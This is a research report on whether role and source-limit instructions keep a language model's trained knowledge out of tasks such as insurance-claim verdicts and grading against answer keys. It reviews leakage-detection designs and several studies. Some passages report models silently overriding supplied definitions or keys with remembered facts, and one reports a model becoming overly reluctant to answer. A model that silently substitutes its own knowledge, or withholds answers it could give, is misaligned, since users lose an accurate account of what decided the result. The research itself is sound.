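# Whether a Role Definition and "Use Only These Sources" Can Keep a Language Model's Outside Knowledge Out of a Task

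## What the two instructions ask for, and how leakage is detected

People who use large language models for specialised judgements, such as whether an insurance claim meets the terms of a policy, often want the judgement to rest only on particular documents. They usually try to achieve this with two instructions. A *role definition* tells the model what role to take, such as an expert examiner or a person who knows little about the subject. A *source limit* tells the model to rely only on the documents provided, or only on knowledge up to a stated date.

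*Outside knowledge* here means the facts, definitions and standards that a model learned in training but may not use for the task. *Supplied material* means the documents, rules, definitions or answer key that the user gives the model for the task. *Leakage* occurs when outside knowledge enters the result even though an instruction excludes it.

### How a model comes to hold knowledge

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text by making it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody enters facts directly, but the model predicts what follows "The capital of Germany is" better if its parameters make "Berlin" more likely, so training adjusts them in that direction. The model learns the usual meaning of a word such as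 "flood" in the same way.

Research papers call the result parametric knowledge. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, defines it as what a model draws from its weights (another word for parameters) when the prompt contains no facts. *LUMOS* (2026) describes four stages: exposure to a fact in the training text, a trace of it in the model's internal states, a shift in the probabilities of possible next words, and the words the model produces. These stages are a framework for analysis, not a proven causal chain, but they help show that learned knowledge can shift the probabilities, and with them a verdict, without being stated in the output.

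### What a prompt adds

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model when using it. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, the company's guide for developers, recommends building it from an identity, instructions, examples and context. The context section holds the supplied material, which may be private data that was not in the model's training data. KNIME's *Inject context into a prompt*, documentation for a data-analysis program, explains that the user's documents go into the prompt as plain text beside the instruction, with no special "context channel".

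A source limit is therefore more text in the model's input. It can change the answer a good deal, but it does not change the model's parameters. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes methods for locating and modifying single associations inside a model, but a prompt does not do this. After the model processes the words "do not use outside knowledge", it still has everything it learned about floods. The later section on models' internals explains how the model weighs that knowledge against the instruction, and why the instruction is only partly effective. OpenAI's models also give a developer's messages priority over a user's, but this determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict and does not remove any knowledge.

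A short prompt with both instructions might run as follows.

> You are an experienced claims assessor for a property insurer. Below are the flood section of a customer's policy and the report on the loss. Decide whether the policy covers the loss, and give your reason in one or two sentences. Use only the policy and the report. Do not use outside knowledge of insurance, flooding or other policies.

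The first sentence is the role definition, and the last two are the source limit. The limit comes last because, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, a model may drop a prohibition that appears too early in a complex request.

The companies that make the models recommend both instructions. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic recommends a role to focus the model's behaviour and tone, which is a more modest aim than controlling what knowledge it uses. In *Reduce hallucinations*, it advises telling the model to use the provided documents and not its general knowledge. Neither Anthropic nor Google Cloud guarantees that this will work. Anthropic warned in an older version of *Reduce hallucinations* that its techniques reduce errors without eliminating them, and Google Cloud acknowledges that a model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts.

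The two instructions can also conflict. An experienced assessor knows a lot about insurance practice, and the source limit forbids using that knowledge. Google Cloud notes that its models sometimes ignore other instructions to maintain an assigned persona.

### One claim under a narrow definition

Suppose the policy in this prompt defines a flood as a temporary covering by water of at least two acres of normally dry land, or of at least two properties. The policy is invented, but its definition follows a real one. FEMA's *Section II. Definitions*, a training page for claims adjusters from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, has the same two thresholds and also requires the water to come from certain causes, such as the overflow of a river. The federal policy, which FEMA publishes, introduces the definition with "Flood, as used in this flood insurance policy, means". Everyday usage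 is much wider. In FEMA's *Summary of Coverage* (2023), a brochure for policyholders, a flood "in simple terms" is an excess of water on land that is normally dry.

A customer makes a claim for water that collected in the garden of one house after a night of heavy rain and ran into the ground floor. The water covered about half an acre, and the neighbouring properties stayed dry. The policy does not count this as a flood, although most people would.

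A correct reply would be "Not covered, because the water spread over one property and about half an acre, and the policy requires two properties or two acres."

A different reply might be, "Covered. Insurers generally treat rainwater that enters a house from outside as flooding." Neither the policy nor the report contains this statement about insurers. This is *stated leakage*, meaning leakage visible in the text, and a patient reader can catch it by looking for each statement in the sources. It can also accompany a correct verdict. If the model denies the insurance claim for the right reason and then adds that federal flood insurance has a similar rule, the addition doesn't change the outcome but still comes from outside the sources.

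A third reply is harder to deal with: "Covered. Water temporarily covered land that is normally dry, so the loss meets the policy's definition." Every phrase here has a counterpart in the policy, but the reply omits the threshold, which leaves only the everyday meaning of the word. If that everyday meaning caused the error, this is *unstated leakage*: outside knowledge has changed a verdict, rating or probability without being mentioned. But a careless reading of the clause could have produced the same words, and a single reply isn't enough to tell which happened. There is even less evidence when the insurer asks for a number. A model might put the chance that the claim is valid at 65% where the policy and the report alone would support 40%, and nothing in the reply would have to reveal the difference.

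The claim is a case of *knowledge conflict*, in which the supplied material contradicts what the model learned in training. Such conflicts are routine in expert work because experts redefine common words. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest" in political science. One research project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another explicitly excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on the general idea of a protest will misapply at least one of the two definitions. One of the prompts in *Codebook LLMs* resembles the one above. It casts the model as an expert political scientist and adds "Use only the provided labels." Taken literally, that instruction limits which words the model may answer with, but not how it interprets them.

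### How much the limit can cover

No source limit can exclude everything a model learned in training, because the model needs some of that knowledge to read the sources. To apply the flood clause, it needs knowledge that the policy doesn't contain, including English, how a ground floor relates to a house and a house to a property, and the fact that half an acre is less than two acres.

Researchers who study inference from texts encountered this problem long ago. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces guidelines for annotators judging whether one statement follows from another. Annotators had to decide whether a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true, assuming "common background knowledge". They could assume that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee. One item depended on the fact that a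 country's president is also a citizen of it.

A model cannot follow a prompt that excludes more than this. A sample prompt from Google Cloud tells the model not to use its own knowledge "or common sense", and not to make inferences. But the guide also warns that a blanket "do not infer" can make a model fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends asking the model to calculate and deduce from the text without using external information. A source limit can sensibly exclude outside facts, definitions and standards, but it has to let the model use its knowledge of language and common sense.

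The line between inference from the sources and outside knowledge is not sharp. Suppose the loss report had mentioned that the neighbour spent the next morning pumping out her cellar. Most readers would infer that water reached a second property. If the model adds that houses on clay soil usually flood together, it has brought in an outside fact. If it writes that water a foot deep could hardly have stopped at the garden fence, people will disagree about whether that is inference or outside knowledge.

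*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) deals with this through two rules for its annotators. They may use common sense to connect a text with a claim, for example to infer that someone wearing reading glasses has trouble with their sight. They may not treat any part of the claim itself as common knowledge. If the claim describes Vidya, the English chef, as having poor vision, the text has to show that Vidya is English and a chef. This division is workable and seems right for a source limit.

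Other studies draw the boundary differently. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of how faithfully models summarise, has a "benign" class for additions that are clearly not in the passage but that readers accept because world knowledge or logic supports them, and a "questionable" class for cases where annotators disagree. A benign addition may be welcome in a summary, but under a source limit an added fact is leakage even when it is true, since the user asked for a judgement on the policy alone. *CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for checking citations, comes closer to measuring leakage because it has a separate class for sentences that rest solely on the model's own knowledge. However, it classes a partly supported sentence as based on the retrieved sources, so an outside fact that shares a sentence with a supplied one would not be counted.

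### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is a poor test for leakage, because the source usually agrees with what the model learned in training. If a river overflows and covers forty houses, the policy, the everyday meaning of "flood" and ordinary insurance practice all give the same verdict, so a model that ignored the policy would still answer correctly.

A citation does not prove that a model took its answer from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of Germany's capital. A model may take "Berlin" from a document and cite it, or produce "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees. The output is identical in both cases. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind.

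Accuracy can rise while reliance on the source falls. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about scientific papers under the guidance of a larger one. They then changed the passage in each paper that determined the answer. Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%, so a test on those papers alone would have shown an improvement. On the changed papers, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Of the questions the model had answered correctly from the original papers, the share on which it kept the old answer after the change rose from 20.1% to 35.8%.

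Asking the model where its answer came from is not enough either. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let four models answer, altered their stored working state, and then asked each model that question. Removing or replacing the document at that point never changed the reply, but copying in the state from a run with a different document always did. The reply therefore depends on a trace left over from answering. The experiments do not establish whether that trace records the use of the document or only its presence, or how often such replies are accurate.

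### Four designs that can reveal leakage

To detect leakage, a tester needs a task where the source and the model's training do not lead to the same answer. Researchers set this up in four ways, each of which misses some leakage.

The tester can **withhold the source** and see what the model can still answer. Canedo replaces the block of facts with the line "No facts are available" and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) has six leading models guess the answers to questions about documents they cannot see, and separates recall from luck on yes/no and two-way questions. This test measures what a model could leak, but does not show that it would do so when given the document.

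The tester can **alter the source** so that it requires a different answer from the one in the model's memory. For example, if an insurance claim describes water covering three houses on one acre, the tester could raise the policy's thresholds for a flood to five properties and five acres. The event would still be a flood in everyday usage and under the real federal thresholds, but not under the altered policy. A model may have learned the federal definition in training, so a correct verdict under the original wording would not show that it had used the policy. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) applies this method to passages about well-known facts, such as the location of a landmark, and counts whether each answer matches the edited value or the original. Xu and colleagues also updated every other mention that depended on the changed fact, because otherwise the old answer could have come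 from the document itself. Such tests measure *adherence*, which is how often the output is what the supplied material requires when outside knowledge would give a different result.

A tester can **use invented items**, such as people, places or rules that do not exist, so that the model has no memory of them. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions, each with twelve questions, and replaced the real names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. All nine models tested reasoned less well about the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, by up to 15.7% on one class of question. But the models' wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones, so familiar material evidently helps a model in ways other than supplying the answer. The gap between real and invented items is therefore not a rate of leakage.

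**Comparing events from before and after the end of training can reveal leakage.** This method suits instructions that limit sources by date. Suppose an insurer asks a model to estimate whether a river would overflow in a storm, using only forecasts issued before the storm. The model may have learned the outcome if the storm came before its training text ends, but it can't have learned the outcome of a later storm unless it has access to newer information. If its estimates under the same instruction are much better for the earlier storms, and the two groups were about equally hard to predict, leakage is the likely reason.

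## Question-answering tests with and without the source limit

Factual questions are the simplest way to test a source limit. A tester leaves facts out of the sources or alters them, then compares the model's answers with and without the limit. Canedo ran such tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 125 questions are about entries in Wikidata, an open database that stores each fact in three parts, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". For each question, Canedo assembled 50 facts, some that led to the answer and others about related entries. A strict prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list those it used, while a permissive prompt told it to use its own knowledge as well as the facts.

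The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "South Korea" and the model writes only "Korea", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The figures below are averages over all questions and models.

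| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Prompt that allows the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts from an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

### Missing and irrelevant facts

With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when they were free to answer from memory and 0.035 under the strict prompt, so the instruction stopped nearly all the answers they could otherwise give. The exact wording mattered little. Under a second strict prompt, which told them to base their answers "exclusively on the facts provided below", they scored 0.019.

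The 0.299 came from a third, plainer prompt that asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo's summary mistakenly attributes it to the permissive prompt. The error doesn't change the conclusion much, because the gap is so large.

In the wrong-facts test, Canedo gave each question another question's facts. The strict prompt again reduced the score almost to zero. Under the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.231. Almost all of that came from memory, since they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without any facts and 0.006 on the rest.

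Irrelevant facts also affected models differently. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with irrelevant facts and 0.334 with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with irrelevant facts, even though the prompt invited it to use its own knowledge. The two conditions used different prompts, so the size of each change is uncertain. But the mere presence of documents seems to make some models use their own knowledge less, even without a source limit.

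The strict prompt controlled the evidence the models listed less well. When the supplied facts were correct and written as plain sentences, about 10% of the facts the models cited did not match anything in the prompt. Some of these may be stated leakage, and others garbled copies of supplied facts. The scoring program may also have missed some matches, a problem Canedo found had unfairly lowered the citation score for one data format.

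### A retracted finding and an unmeasured cost

Canedo first compared models given the correct facts and the strict prompt with models given no facts and no restriction. The facts appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions classed as needing three links between facts, and by 0.338 on those needing four. This looked like evidence that models reason badly over supplied facts.

The comparison had changed two things at once, because only the models without the facts were allowed to use their memory. When both groups had the strict prompt, the facts raised F1 by 0.268 on the three-link questions and by 0.147 on the four-link questions, though there were only 12 four-link questions and that gain could be chance. Canedo retracted the original finding and warned that the mistake is easy to make, because an instruction to use the facts seems pointless once they are gone, so a tester will naturally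 delete it.

Someone who has good sources and wants the model to stay within them mainly needs to know how much the source limit lowers performance when the supplied facts are correct. The top row of the table suggests a small drop, from 0.627 to 0.579, but this difference is unreliable.

The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", whereas the permissive prompt let the models reply in ordinary prose. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line first and had a fallback method for prose. The strict prompt appeared to lower scores by 0.045 with the fallback on and raise them by 0.039 with it off. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same stored replies, so collecting more replies would not resolve the conflict. Canedo proposes a new experiment in which both prompts require the same format, the scorer has been checked on both kinds of reply, and the restriction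 and the evidence list vary separately.

The drawback of the source limit is easier to see when the sources are incomplete. Of the 117 questions whose answers could have appeared among the collected facts, only 92 had all their answers there. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the software misidentified Alexander Pope and collected facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model that follows the source limit cannot answer this question, even if it learned the answer in training. This makes a general question-answering service less useful, but an insurer might want this behaviour because a claim that the documents cannot settle should go to a person.

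### Why this is an easy case for the instruction

Canedo's strict prompt worked very well when the facts were missing or irrelevant, but the task was easier than most specialised judgements. Each answer was a name, a date or a short list, so the model could check whether it appeared in the supplied facts and, if it didn't, say so instead of answering from memory.

There was also no knowledge conflict, because the irrelevant facts came from another question and were not chosen to contradict the right answer. Facts about Jenson Button, for example, do not contradict the correct location of Pope's grave.

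In the flood claim from the previous section, the model can't decline, because the policy contains a definition and the insurer wants a verdict. It has to apply the policy's sense of "flood" instead of the everyday one, and it may use the everyday sense without saying so. The score of 0.035 is good evidence that an instruction can stop a model from reciting facts, but weak evidence that it can stop a model from judging by a learned standard. Tests with swapped answer keys and reassigned definitions, covered in later sections, measure that more directly. The closest question-answering test gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned.

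### Passages that contradict memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) generated such passages automatically in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One original passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", but this one answered "Germany".

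They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s how often it gives the substitute. The ratio is 0 if the model never reverts to the original. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, so a model can have a low ratio and still often be wrong.

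When the answer in a passage was replaced with a substitute, a model trained on Natural Questions, a large set of questions with Wikipedia passages, gave the substitute no more than half the time in most tests. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Clumsy edits to the passages may explain some of the failures, since human readers found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

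These were small models trained specifically to answer questions from passages, and Longpre and colleagues did not test a source-limit instruction. They found that training the models on altered passages made reversion negligible. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a follow-up with several documents per question, still found 2–15% memorization after every document had been altered.

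Once models could follow written instructions, researchers could test the effect of wording instead of training. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave altered passages to an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation and to a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the models' memorization ratios on Natural Questions.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
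|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| Question ends with "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Separate instruction to read the passage and answer | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| Passage quoted as Bob's words, question about Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Bob's opinion and the separate instruction | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| The same, with worked examples that use altered passages | 3.0% | 5.2% |

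Adding the phrase "based on the given text", which is much like an ordinary source limit, roughly halved how often GPT-3.5 reverted to answers it had learned in training. Presenting the text as Bob's words and asking for Bob's opinion reduced this further. Zhou and colleagues reason that a model may already have learned the one correct answer to a question about the world, but can only answer a question about someone's opinion from what that person said.

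The kind of example mattered even more than the wording. With the plain prompt, worked examples based on unaltered passages raised GPT-3.5's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. In those examples the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so they don't show the model that it should follow the passage when the two conflict. Adding examples to a prompt can therefore increase the model's reliance on memory, especially since people naturally choose typical cases.

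The gains also depended on the task. When the models had to identify the relation between two people or organisations named in a text, adding "based on the given text" slightly raised GPT-3.5's ratio, from 22.5% to 24.6%. The full combination with altered examples still reduced it to 11.6%.

Longpre and colleagues found that larger models reverted to their memorized answers more often. Zhou and colleagues found the same across their full set of questions, because larger models know more of the answers. But among only the questions whose answers each model already knew, larger models reverted less often.

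Zhou and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence on whether the source limit makes a model less accurate. When the passages were unaltered and agreed with what GPT-3.5 had learned, its replies contained the right answer 92.1% of the time with the plain prompt and 90.5% with Bob's opinion and the instruction. This drop is small, but the model could have answered these questions without the passages.

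Llama 2 lost many more correct answers in a test where the documents sometimes lacked the answer and the model could choose "I don't know". With the combined prompt and no examples, it correctly declined 36.7% of the unanswerable questions and got 88.7% of the answerable ones right. Adding three worked examples raised correct refusals to 91.8% but made the model too reluctant to answer, cutting its accuracy on answerable questions to 43.5%. GPT-3.5 answered every answerable question correctly under all the prompts without examples, while its rate of correct refusals rose from 30.6% to 87.8%. The test had only 113 questions, but the contrast suggests that too much restriction is mostly a problem for weaker models.

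Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, tested similar wording on material the models could not have seen in training. One passage described an invented version of a hospital, and the other came from financial analyses less than ten days old. The prompt presented the passage as a quotation from a fictitious person named Jodie W. Jenkins and added "Answer according to Jodie W. Jenkins."

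Presenting the passage as a quotation from a supposed speaker, Jodie, and asking for an answer according to Jodie raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over the passage and question alone. GPT-4 improved from 94% to 98% on the hospital questions and from 74% to 82% on the financial ones. Each set had 50 questions, so its gain on the hospital set was two questions. When Addlesee kept the quotation from Jodie but asked for an answer according to UnitedHealth or Bloomberg, GPT-4 scored 92% and 74%, no better than with the plain prompt. Some weaker models gained from this mismatched wording, and the smallest Llama 2 model rose from 56% to 72% on the hospital questions. But every model did better when the prompt asked for an answer according to Jodie.

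Only a few of these questions involved a knowledge conflict. The financial passage mentioned that Twitter had been renamed X, but the smallest Llama 2 model still answered that the name had not changed until it received the Jodie prompt. Addlesee also reports that models with this prompt still answered trivia questions and told jokes. The prompt made them use the passage for questions it covered, but did not confine them to it.

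### How later models weigh documents against memory

By 2024 the larger worry for many researchers was that models accept documents too readily. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, with documents that sometimes gave the wrong answer. When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31.3% of the time and kept its own 58.5% of the time. The paper's abstract puts the rate of adopting wrong documents at over 60%, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 reached that level.

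Models were less likely to adopt a value from a supplied document the further that value was from the correct one. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. It answered 30 mg when the document contained that correct figure, and 45 mg when the document contained that incorrect one. When the figure in the document was 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again. Models also kept their original answers more often when they had assigned those answers a high probability.

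People who rely on a source limit supply their own rules and definitions mainly because these differ from the usual ones. If the pattern carries over from numbers to rules, a model is most likely to override the most unusual provisions. Wu and colleagues used a standard template for questions about documents, so their main figures describe how models behave under that template and do not isolate the effect of a source limit.

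*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by adding the user as a third source. The study tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school arithmetic. Each model answered first without help, then again after reading a short true or false statement, such as "The answer is bank, documents say" or "The answer is bank, I assume".

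Statements from both documents and users often changed the models' answers, and those from documents did so slightly more often. Models that had answered correctly on their own kept the right answer only 31% of the time after a false statement from a document, and 41% of the time after one from a user. Models that had answered incorrectly switched to the right answer 90% of the time after a correct statement from a document, and 87% of the time after one from a user.

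Li and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a correct answer rose when the model already knew it, when the user stated it and when a document stated it, then expressed each effect as a share of the total. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The model's own knowledge accounted for 44.3% of the total on average and 77.1% for GPT-4o. On the common-sense questions, the median share for documents rose from 21.7% to 35.8% when the document's statement came directly before the question and the user's came earlier. A long prompt that puts other material between the rules and the case may therefore weaken the rules' influence, although one-line statements are a poor stand-in for a real policy.

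Li and colleagues also tested instructions to use only one source, and report detailed results for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model (one trained to write out extended working before it answers). One instruction was roughly the reverse of a source limit, telling the model to use only its internal knowledge and ignore anything users or documents said. The share for the model's own knowledge rose from 45.6% to 60.0%. With this instruction, the model kept its right answer after a false statement 56.5% of the time, up from 45.3%, so it still abandoned a right answer in more than two-fifths of these cases.

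When instructed to use only the user's statement, the model kept its own correct answer 33.2% of the time. This figure also includes cases where the false statement came from a document, which the instruction excluded, so it does not measure the rate of leakage.

The design may make the instructions look weaker than they are, because the model wrote out its reasoning first and saw the instruction only when it had to choose an answer letter. However, Li and colleagues observed the same patterns when the model answered without extended reasoning, so the timing is probably not the whole explanation. The instructions seem to change how much weight the model gives each source without reducing any to zero.

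None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Canedo tested the newest models of the group, but did not supply facts chosen to contradict what the models had learned. These studies therefore don't show how well the best current models obey a source limit when the sources contradict what the models have learned.

### Should a model follow a false source?

Overriding the source can be good. If a leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 300 mg when the correct figure is 30 mg, a patient is safer with a model that does not repeat the error. Addlesee showed the danger of repeating a source's errors by planting a false statement in the hospital prompt. A model then told patients that they could drive three hours after taking aspirin.

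This is a good argument for rewarding true answers, but answering truthfully is different from adhering to the source, and tests differ in which they reward. Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model adopts a false document's answer over its own correct one. FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, contains 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. According to *aiXamine* (2025), when a context contradicts common knowledge, the correct response in FaithEval is to follow the context. GPT-4o's 60.8% is therefore a failure rate by Wu and colleagues' standard but would be a success rate by FaithEval's.

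*HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often revert to common knowledge on this part of FaithEval, and notes that developers have prioritized accuracy about the real world. That priority is sensible for most users, but it can make a source limit less effective. Li and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on a mixture of true and false statements so that it would resist the false ones. After training, the model kept a right answer against a false statement 67% of the time, up from 18%. But it also became harder to correct, accepting a correct statement over its own wrong answer 65% of the time, down from 92%.

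Someone who asks for a safe dose wants the truth, while a person asking whether a policy covers a loss wants its terms applied. The two-acre threshold in the flood policy is a contract term and cannot be false the way a dose can, so a model that replaces it with the everyday meaning of "flood" does not correct an error.

Some cases are less clear, because a policy may contain a misprint or a mark scheme may contain a wrong answer. Even then, silently overriding the source is a poor solution, because the user can't tell that it happened. It would be better for the model to apply the source as written and report the possible error separately. FaithEval rewards similar behavior when two documents disagree: the model is supposed to report the conflict rather than pick a side.

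A source limit can allow for possible mistakes in the source. The insurer's prompt might add, "If something in the policy looks like a mistake, apply it as written and describe the problem in a separate note." The model is then allowed to use outside knowledge in the note, where the insurer can see it, but not in the verdict.

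## Grading against a supplied answer key

Marking an answer against a key should be easy for a language model, because it only has to compare two short texts. When the key is correct, it is hard to tell whether the model is using outside knowledge, because the key usually matches what the model remembers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen models false keys and measured how often the models still followed them.

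### How the swap works

The researchers took up to 1,000 questions from each of four collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). For each question, they replaced the answer in the key with a wrong one. In a *random swap*, the replacement was the answer to another question in the same collection and of the same type, so one person's name, for example, replaced another's. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that someone might make, and the researchers kept it only if none of the thirteen models treated it as correct.

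GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each question, one matching the true key and one matching the false key. Every model marked both answers under both keys. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, which gives these four pairings:

| Key | Answer to be marked | Mark the key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Buffon (true) | Gianluigi Buffon | Correct |
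| Gianluigi Buffon (true) | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II (false) | Gianluigi Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II (false) | Joyce John II | Correct |

Accuracy is the share of marks that agree with the key. With N questions and two answers to each, it is

accuracy = marks that agree with the key / 2N

Lee and colleagues calculated this separately for true and false keys and called the difference the gap. Their standard prompt, a widely used OpenAI template, tells the model to accept an answer that contains the important information in the key. The prompt does not restrict which sources the model may use.

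### What the scores mean

When the key is false, a grader that follows it scores 100%. One that rejects every answer scores 50%, because it correctly rejects the true answer, which doesn't match the key, but wrongly rejects the answer that does. Accepting every answer also scores 50%. A grader that marks purely from memory gets both wrong and scores 0%.

With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and the score of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. These scores don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes, but Lee and colleagues also report the two halves of each score.

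| Model, SciQ with false keys from random swaps | True answers rejected, as the key requires | Key-matching answers accepted, as the key requires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer. It must have marked both answers wrong on at least 71.5% of the questions, as if an answer had to both match the key and be true. Qwen-2.5-72B graded partly from memory. It accepted 76.9% of the true answers that contradicted the key and rejected 52.9% of the answers that matched it. On at least 29.8% of the questions it made both mistakes, giving the same marks it would have given from memory alone. The small reasoning model usually accepted an answer if it matched either the key or the facts.

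These differences would matter to an insurer. The flooded garden in the earlier example is a flood in everyday usage but not under the policy. A grader like GPT-4o might correctly deny that claim because it fails one of the two tests. It might also wrongly deny a claim that met an unusual definition in the policy but not the everyday one. A grader like the small reasoning model might pay both claims, although the policy covers only the second.

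The standard prompt asks for a single letter, so the response doesn't show this leakage. It became visible when the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step. For the question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false key and the answer to be marked were both Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that "the correct answer should be Shere Khan" and marked the answer wrong. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that GPT-4o had marked correctly without step-by-step reasoning but incorrectly with it. In all 50, it explicitly appealed to outside knowledge. The researchers selected only failures, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is good evidence of the cause.

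### Which keys the models resist

Random swaps did much more damage than plausible ones. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B lost 59.8 points with random swaps and 13.2 with plausible swaps. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with altered documents.

The gap also grew with the fame of the person in the key. Every model followed the key less when it included a very well-known person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it included an obscure one. The researchers suggest that a model has strong associations with a famous person that contradict the key, and few with an unknown one.

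The gap was larger for stable facts than for changing ones. It was small for FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly, and generally largest for SciQ, which covers settled science that has probably appeared many times in the training text. A later section explains why strongly learned facts are harder to override.

As a control, Lee and colleagues took questions that a model answered differently from the true key and replaced the key's answer with the model's. The gap nearly disappeared, so the models can follow the marking procedure when the key agrees with their own answers.

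In the control questions, the original key contradicted the model's answer, a conflict the paper doesn't discuss. The models still followed that key about as well as the swapped one. Similarly, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models that had answered a question wrongly still marked it accurately once they had the key. So disagreement alone isn't enough to cause leakage. The models probably held their wrong answers weakly or recognised the true answer, whereas the main experiment contradicted facts they knew well.

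### Whether instructions help

Prompts for model graders already use both a role and a source limit. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) begins "You are an expert evaluator" and later adds "Do not rely on external knowledge." Lee and colleagues are unusual in testing such a limit when the answer key may differ from the model's own knowledge. Their *Direct* prompt warns the model of this and forbids using "outside knowledge, web access, or personal beliefs" to override the key.

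They tested this and other remedies on GPT-4o only. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points for random swaps, then for plausible swaps.

| Collection | Standard prompt | Direct (source limit) | Worked examples with swapped keys | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 |
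| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 |

The source limit cut the gap by 30–40% for random swaps but only 5–14% for plausible ones. The smaller reduction is discouraging because a specialist's definition is more likely to resemble a plausible swap than a random one.

Worked examples barely helped, and they slightly widened every plausible-swap gap. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that examples based on altered passages worked well. Their model had to produce an answer from a passage, while GPT-4o had to declare a false statement correct. Declaring a false statement correct may be harder, but nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

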